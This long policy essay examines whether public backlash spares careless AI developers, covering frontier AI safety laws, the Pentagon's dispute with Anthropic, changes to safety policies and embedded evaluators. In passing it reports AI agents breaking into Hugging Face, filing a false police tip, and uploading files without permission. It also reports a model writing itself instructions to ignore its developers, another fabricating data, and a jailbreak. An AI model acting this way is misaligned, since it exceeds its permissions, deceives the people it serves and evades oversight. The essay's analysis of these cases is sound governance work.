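All of these problems became public without the company reporting them. Grok posted its images where anyone could count them, and Garcia had her son's messages. Even Meta's leaked rules described behaviour that outsiders had already found. In April 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters who posed as teenagers had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations. The leak made things worse for Meta because it showed that staff had approved some of this in advance. When exposure is almost certain, a company gains nothing by staying silent.

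Before there were victims, though, X had benefited from staying silent about Grok's risks. European law requires it to identify and reduce the risks its platform creates. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. These serious warning signs attracted far less attention than the images did.

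Suppose the danger had been a new model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. A safety team of two or three people might never test for this. Even if they did, and found the model dangerous, there would be no victim who could sue and no pictures for researchers to count. A more careful developer that ran the same test and published the result would get the bad press instead. Nothing that happened to xAI, Character.AI or Meta counts against this part of the backlash argument.

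Many problems fall somewhere between a public image and a private test result:

| Problem | Who can notice it without the developer's help | Does silence protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats or images | Users, families and reporters | Hardly at all |
| Pollution or noise from a data centre | Neighbours | Hardly at all |
| Dangerous behaviour in a released model | Outside testers, if they look for it | Partly |
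| A break-in at another organisation | The victim, if it notices | Only if the victim misses it |
| Dangerous abilities in an unreleased model | Nobody, unless there is a leak or an inspection | Almost completely |
| A near miss on the developer's own computers | Nobody, unless there is a leak or an inspection | Almost completely |

The claim that backlash spares careless developers is therefore false for harms that users and neighbours can see. Developers with bad safety records face backlash over these harms, and so do startups. The claim is much more plausible for problems that only the developer can observe. These include some of the dangers that most worry people who fear a catastrophe, at least until the model is released or something goes badly wrong.

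## Which developers do AI safety laws leave out?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that to some degree require AI developers to report dangers that nobody outside the company can see. Concern about AI is usually vague, but a law has to specify who it covers, so these laws apply only to developers above a certain size. A smaller developer can keep such dangers to itself without breaking these laws, however careless it is.

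The laws set their thresholds mainly by revenue and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. None sets its threshold by how careful a developer is, so whether the laws exempt careless developers depends on whether those developers are small.

### What each law requires

The table compares *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission explains them in its *General FAQ*.

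| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^23 for basic duties (a guideline); over 10^25 for the strictest |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York | "Without undue delay" |
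| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the strictest tier must test its models |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some paperwork if free and below the strictest tier |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |

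The states call a developer above both thresholds a "large frontier developer". It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All three states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

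A developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue has much lighter duties. It must report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to the Illinois General Assembly's records, the version of SB 315 that passed the Senate has the same limits as New York's.

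These sums are small for the companies involved. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

California and New York both considered tougher rules. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill had fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it, Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

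### Which companies are covered

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly count as large frontier developers. Their revenue is far above $500 million. They don't routinely publish their training compute, but they can easily afford a training run of 10^26 operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

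Meta and xAI are very probably covered too. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. xAI's own revenue can't exempt it, because the states add in the revenue of companies under the same control, and SpaceX now owns xAI. So all five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's ranking seem to have the same duties, although their grades range from C+ to F.

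A startup with plenty of funding but little revenue can be exempt from some requirements. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without having a product. By the estimate above, it could afford several training runs of 10^26 operations. It hasn't said whether it has done one. If it has, and its revenue is still below $500 million, it must report serious incidents to California but doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It also wouldn't have to provide the basic report until it released a model. Safe Superintelligence may be very careful, but the same exemptions would apply to a reckless startup with the same finances.

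New York's original bill might have more fully covered a startup that spends heavily on training before it earns revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Lawmakers then adopted California's definitions, which use revenue instead.

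An open-weight model can fall in the EU's strictest tier, for "systemic risk", but outside the laws of the three states. Meta said that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold for that tier but less than half the states' threshold of 10^26. Mistral doesn't publish enough about its training to show whether any of its models has passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the company's open-weight Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25, which would also put it above the EU's threshold and below the states'.

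The EU exempts open models from only some of its AI rules. A developer that gives its model away and publishes the weights doesn't have to write documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, and doesn't need a European representative. It still has to publish a summary of its training data and follow copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to models in the systemic-risk tier, which includes the most powerful open models.

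In practice, open weights may still weaken the duty to report incidents. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it. If other people run copies elsewhere, the developer may never learn of an incident, and California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns of one.

Companies that fine-tune other developers' models are mostly outside these laws. Character.AI came to rely on other developers' open models, and its computing bill for January to August 2026 was less than half the estimated cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations. Much of that bill was presumably for running the chatbots rather than training them. Its revenue was also far below $500 million. The state laws would not have covered Character.AI, and in any case they address catastrophes rather than harm to individual children.

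It is harder to tell whether the laws cover a company that fine-tunes a model already over the threshold. Suppose the original training run took 2 × 10^26 operations and the second company adds 10^24. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the most natural reading of those words excludes the second company. But both laws count the original training run towards the model's total, so a lawyer could argue that it also counts towards the second company's. Illinois leaves more room for this argument because its law omits the words about what the person has used.

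The EU has a clearer rule, although its guidelines aren't legally binding. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could use almost 2 × 10^25 to modify it without taking on those duties. A model built from scratch with that much compute would fall in the strictest tier. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the limit is one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, when the original compute of a systemic-risk model is unknown.

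### Which incidents developers must report

The state laws also leave out many incidents at the companies they cover, because they require reports only of a "critical safety incident". This includes a loss of control or a theft of model weights that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

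California's law was already in force, but it probably didn't require reports of most of the incidents that caused OpenAI and Anthropic so much trouble in 2026. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the company would have to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it in the way the law specifies. Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't have to report its false police tip and visa applications.

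When the laws do require an incident report, all three states exempt it from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals. This should reduce the damage from bad headlines, but not the legal risk. Illinois sends the reports straight to its attorney general, who can also sue for fines.

Like voluntary disclosure, the deadlines for reporting incidents favour developers that don't look for them. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin before a developer is certain that an incident has occurred, but only once it has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois's audits may help, since the auditor must assess a developer's internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two.

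### Should small developers be exempt?

The best reason to exempt small companies is that compliance has fixed costs. Suppose writing a safety framework, assessing risks and paying lawyers costs $5 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $10 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. It might reasonably prefer to spend that money on engineers who could make its model safer.

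The largest training runs are the most likely to produce abilities that nobody has seen before. Once people have used a model for a year, they know much more about what a slightly weaker one can do. California's legislators said they wanted to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening the smaller companies behind them. Compute is also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before they know what a model will be able to do.

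But neither measure tracks danger very well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Revenue is worse, since it measures how much a company sells. The revenue figure also comes from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

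DeepSeek shows how much a developer can do below the thresholds. It reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a standard approximation, training took six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and one-thirtieth of the states' threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built from V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek is Chinese, but a startup in Paris or San Francisco could use similar methods.

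This problem will probably get worse. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first takes 8 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 two years later, and after that a developer could reach it without crossing the states' threshold. The ability may be old and well understood by then, but it would still be dangerous if it helped somebody make a biological weapon.

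When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with the same gap. SB 53 states that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and it requires officials to recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can already place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the strictest tier if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

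### Do safety laws protect the large laboratories?

Other critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that safety laws burden newcomers and protect the large laboratories that ask for them. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would shield them from startups and open-source competitors. After Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised its allowances for startups but warned that the law could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

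Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in which developers AI safety laws cover. It has backed startups, including Safe Superintelligence and Character.AI, that benefit from rules applying only to larger firms. But it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it doesn't simply represent small companies against big ones.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, also has an interest in the law, because it requires competitors to publish the kind of safety framework Anthropic had already published voluntarily. Other large developers have been less supportive. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, announced that it would oppose RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores in his run for Congress. Politicians also benefit from looking tough on the industry. When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Daily Herald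 quoted him blaming federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests".

The state laws give little support to the complaint that they entrench large developers. A startup that trains below 10^26 operations has no duties under them. One that exceeds that threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish a short list of facts that it would probably put in a product announcement anyway, tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights, and report serious incidents. It doesn't need an auditor, even in Illinois. These burdens are too light to keep newcomers out of a business where one training run can cost over $100 million.

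The complaint is stronger in Europe, where low revenue doesn't exempt anyone from the strictest tier. At the prices assumed above, 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million. A startup that spends this much must evaluate its model, protect it against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't belong in that tier, but this also takes time and lawyers. Critics can also reasonably worry that American legislators will lower their thresholds later.

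The state laws probably also reduce the advantage of being careless. They add little to the costs of a careful developer that already publishes a framework and tests for catastrophic risks, but a large developer that does neither has to start doing both. A boycott or a bad headline, by contrast, can drive customers away from a careful developer without requiring anything of its rivals.

All three laws make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and California and New York fine them if they don't. A developer that makes detailed promises therefore gives prosecutors more to check than one that makes vague promises. New York limits this problem by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", words that California's law leaves out. Fines of $1 million may be too small to make developers rewrite their frameworks, but the embarrassment of being sued could matter more.

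### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for something similar without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

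All five American developers with a safety grade signed the accord, so on paper it doesn't single out the careful ones. No startup like Safe Superintelligence signed it. Nvidia mainly makes chips, though it also releases open models.

Nobody can sue a company for breaking its promises under the accord, so the accord depends on companies' fear of criticism. That fear is probably strongest at developers whose customers and staff expect them to be careful, though the best-graded ones still weakened their pledges to pause. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, whether or not they signed the accord.

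## Has pressure made careful developers less cautious or less open?

The most capable models could become more dangerous even if a careful developer stays in the lead, because that developer might drop some of its safeguards or stop telling outsiders what it finds.

It's hard to tell whether public backlash has made careful developers less cautious or less open, because several kinds of pressure act on the same companies. Angry members of the public mostly want developers to be more careful. Governments often want that too, but in 2026 the Pentagon punished a developer for limiting what its models could do. Competitors add pressure by moving fast. If a developer becomes less careful because of the Pentagon or a competitor, calming the public won't help.

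### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude, but the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

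On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The government argued that the military can't depend on a product whose maker might stop it from doing things that are legal. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled in the Pentagon's favour, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is also a democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove the officials who run the military but not a company's executives. But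 this is a better argument for hiring a different supplier than for making every contractor drop Claude too.

Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking out, and the courts have disagreed with each other. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, threw out one of two designations. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that they didn't matter under that law. The dissenting judge thought that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law describes.

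Anthropic had challenged the September ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ban still applies to work for the Pentagon but not for the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic lost business in the dispute but kept both of its limits. OpenAI took on classified work at about the same time, so in this market the Pentagon's pressure against caution helped a rival with a slightly lower safety grade. Public backlash partly made up for this, as the QuitGPT boycott sent customers to Anthropic.

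The dispute may affect other developers more. A $200 million contract isn't much to a company worth nearly $1 trillion, but a smaller one might find it hard to turn down. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could let officials target American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way, using a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers. A developer that wants to limit military use of its models now has to consider losing not only the contract but also its customers among defence contractors.

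### The order that took two models offline

In June, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order barred all foreign citizens from using them, including employees of American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Anthropic took the models offline worldwide for about 18 days. It would have been hard to comply any other way, because a company can't easily check every user's citizenship.

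The government acted after officials found a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's built-in safeguards. Mythos is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, so officials had reason to worry about foreign attackers. But an American criminal could presumably have used the same jailbreak. The technology industry complained that the government had no consistent approach to regulating advanced models, and the European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against America's partners.

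Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, presents the shutdown as a case of Anthropic's warnings being used against it. The company had spent months telling the public that AI was dangerous, which may have helped officials justify pulling its models. But the jailbreak explains the order more directly. Unlike the Pentagon's demand, the order also gave Anthropic a reason to strengthen its safeguards, so it is weak evidence that pressure makes developers less cautious. It does show that the government can seriously harm the developer with the best safety grade.

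### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, three days before Trump and Hegseth's announcement. The old policy was built around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The table shows the main changes and draws mostly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

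| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | No longer implies this |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Protection against governments stealing a model | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own in some cases | Anthropic needn't adopt the stricter industry recommendations alone |
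| Competitors with stronger safeguards | No general promise to match them | Anthropic will try to match them if the cost is similar |
| Assessing overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute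 RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it enthusiastically. He wrote that the old policy had created enormous pressure to conclude that models weren't dangerous, because any other conclusion might have forced Anthropic to stop work. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to get worse. He also argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This is close to the last step of the backlash argument, though Karnofsky was explaining why Anthropic shouldn't promise to slow down, not complaining about public anger.

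Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They argued that breaking a promise to pause would have brought Anthropic a lot of scrutiny, while reporting an unacceptable risk and justifying the model's release anyway won't cause the same alarm. They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and because the old policy had an escape clause. They also valued the new reports. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

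Anthropic has at least begun to let outsiders check its reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the February Risk Report, even though Version 3.0 requires external review only in certain cases and Anthropic's models didn't yet meet the conditions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

Anthropic says the Pentagon's ultimatum had nothing to do with version 3.0, and it's probably right, despite the suspicious timing. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The policy also concerns catastrophic risks, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had rewritten the policy to please the Pentagon, it would have been strange to refuse the Pentagon's main demand the same week.

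Competition is a better explanation. Anthropic itself cites its competitors, and the other three top-graded developers have weakened their own pledges to pause. The lack of a law binding every developer also contributed, because such a law would have made it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise. Nothing suggests that the public was angry at Anthropic for being too careful.

Backlash could still affect what companies promise next. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise to pause was firmer than it was. Their complaint is fair, and a promise means little if a company can drop it without criticism. But Karnofsky worried about companies being afraid to admit mistakes and change policies that don't work. A developer that watched this episode might decide to promise as little as possible.

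### The model that British testers didn't get

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

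Anthropic didn't explain its decision. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since the institute had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. If so, this would be a clear case of a careful developer becoming less open because openness had hurt it. But Anthropic was about to invite other outsiders to examine its models and publish their findings, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to avoid bad news.

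Pressure from Washington seems more likely. The first organisations to get Mythos 5.1 were all American and vetted, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Minval Politika reported that some British officials suspected the White House had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, though nobody had confirmed it. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. After the June order, Anthropic had a particularly good reason to do what the government wanted.

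If this explanation is right, frontier developers became less open to one of the world's best testers for reasons that had little to do with the public. American officials may have examined the models instead, but two governments are more likely to catch a dangerous problem than one.

### OpenAI's disclosures and dismissals

On 16 September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and another that searched for other people's leaked passwords to online services, then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Others uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The earliest incident happened the previous October, about 11 months before the public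 learned of it.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident, and staff who think the company has wrongly decided not to disclose one can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI also says it will report straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. More complicated cases will take longer.

This third category leaves a large gap because it will generally cover complex cases involving other organisations, like the incidents that caused OpenAI the most trouble. For example, the new deadlines probably wouldn't have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach any sooner. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI meets the shorter deadlines, since they usually don't know when an employee flagged a case.

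Still, this was an increase in openness, and backlash is the best explanation. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had known about some of these incidents for months without publishing them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no disclosure standards, and that it hoped to inform future regulations. OpenAI therefore also has a commercial motive, because a company that writes the first rules has a good chance of getting rules it finds acceptable.

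OpenAI's treatment of some of its safety researchers looks worse. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

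These statements don't establish who is right. An AI company has secrets that competitors and foreign governments want to steal, so it needs rules about who may share what, and it would have to enforce them against safety researchers too. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. If the two researchers are right, OpenAI may have reacted to scrutiny by trying to control what outsiders could learn, which would be the effect critics of backlash fear.

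### Letting outsiders in

Independent evaluators have usually tested a developer's models from outside. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators would control what they publish, explain what access they had, and have no other significant business with the company they assess.

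Both companies have started to keep their pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced embedded assessments with four organisations on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main limit or conflict of interest |
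|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with employee-like access | None obvious from the announcement |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have a joint business group |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models try to subvert safeguards | OpenAI chooses which staff it can freely speak to |
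| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and test its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

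Anthropic has come closer to doing what it promised, at least with METR. Accenture is a much weaker choice of evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Accenture's business with Anthropic conflicts with the condition in the evaluators' letter. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator.

OpenAI's programme falls short of employee-like access. Employees can normally talk to their colleagues and read internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve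 OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This would seriously hinder an employee who wanted to report something quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

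The assessors do have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and are allowed to explain publicly what they couldn't examine. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand cuts just because a finding is unflattering, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce will have only six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved some credit for embedding assessors at all, but had plainly not kept Altman's promise.

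These pledges are the best evidence that backlash can make careful developers more open. Amodei made his after the summer's break-ins and after researchers had publicly warned about the technology as they left Anthropic. Altman quickly matched it, so competition this time encouraged a company to promise more. The White House also encouraged outside evaluation through its voluntary accord, and IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its programme as part of its commitments under that accord.

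The effect of backlash on openness may depend on what companies fear. Participation in Stanford's transparency index had already collapsed in 2025, before any of these incidents, so companies can become secretive without a scandal. After the scandals of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic struggled to look trustworthy without outside help, and each published more than before. But OpenAI still faced investigations and lawsuits, including one that California filed the same week OpenAI announced its assessors, so it had reasons both to let evaluators in and to control what they could find. Apollo's reports should help the public judge which mattered more, because Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something that OpenAI employees told Apollo.

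## Would slowing the careful developers let less careful ones take the lead?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work in 2026, for between 11 days and about four months. The last step of the backlash argument is that delays like these help less careful American developers. Whether they do depends mainly on how far behind those developers start, how fast they move during the delay, and whether another careful developer is close enough to take the lead instead.

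### How a pause uses up a lead

Suppose a leading developer is L months ahead of a follower. It then stops for P months, while the follower works at a share s of its normal speed. The lead that remains is

L − s × P

When a developer with a 4-month lead pauses for 2 months, it keeps a 2-month lead if its follower continues at full speed, or a 3-month lead if the follower works at half speed. If the pause continued, the follower would catch up after 4 months at full speed or 8 months at half speed.

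A follower may slow down when the leader stops, because followers owe a lot of their progress to leaders. They can train their own models on a better model's answers, read the leaders' papers, and see from the leaders' products which ideas are worth spending money on. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scores higher than either of them on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, but its release had shown other developers that such models worked.

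For a pause of a few weeks, s is probably close to 1, because followers are still learning from models that the leader has already released. It should fall during a longer pause as they run out of things to copy. But s could also rise above 1 if the leader's staff and customers leave for followers, or if investors put more money into followers because they see a chance for them to overtake. There is no good measurement of s, so it's safest to assume that followers keep going at full speed.

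The formula also assumes that the leader does nothing during the pause. If it keeps working at a fraction r of its usual speed, the lead shrinks by (s − r) × P instead. A company that stops its largest training run but continues with smaller experiments might have an r of 0.25. If s is 1, a two-month pause would then shrink its lead by a month and a half.

Permanent precautions can slow a developer more than a pause does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing power they use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. On a fixed budget, that leaves the models with about 83% of the computing power they would have had without monitoring. If OpenAI's progress slowed in proportion, which is pessimistic because progress also depends on people and ideas, it would lose one month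 in every six to a rival that monitored nothing, and a 4-month lead would last two years.

A slowdown can also hurt a leader that stays in front. A developer that is 4 months ahead can stop for 2 months to fix a dangerous problem and still be in the lead. If it has already lost 3 of those months, the same stop would put it behind, and its managers will be more tempted to call the problem minor.

### How far ahead are the careful developers?

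Leads in AI are short. GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Top models also fall in the rankings quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when it came out in November 2025, but a later version of Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page ranks it 55th of 240 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking.

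The table shows each developer's best score among models released by mid-August 2026. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag in months is the gap in points divided by 14 and multiplied by 12.

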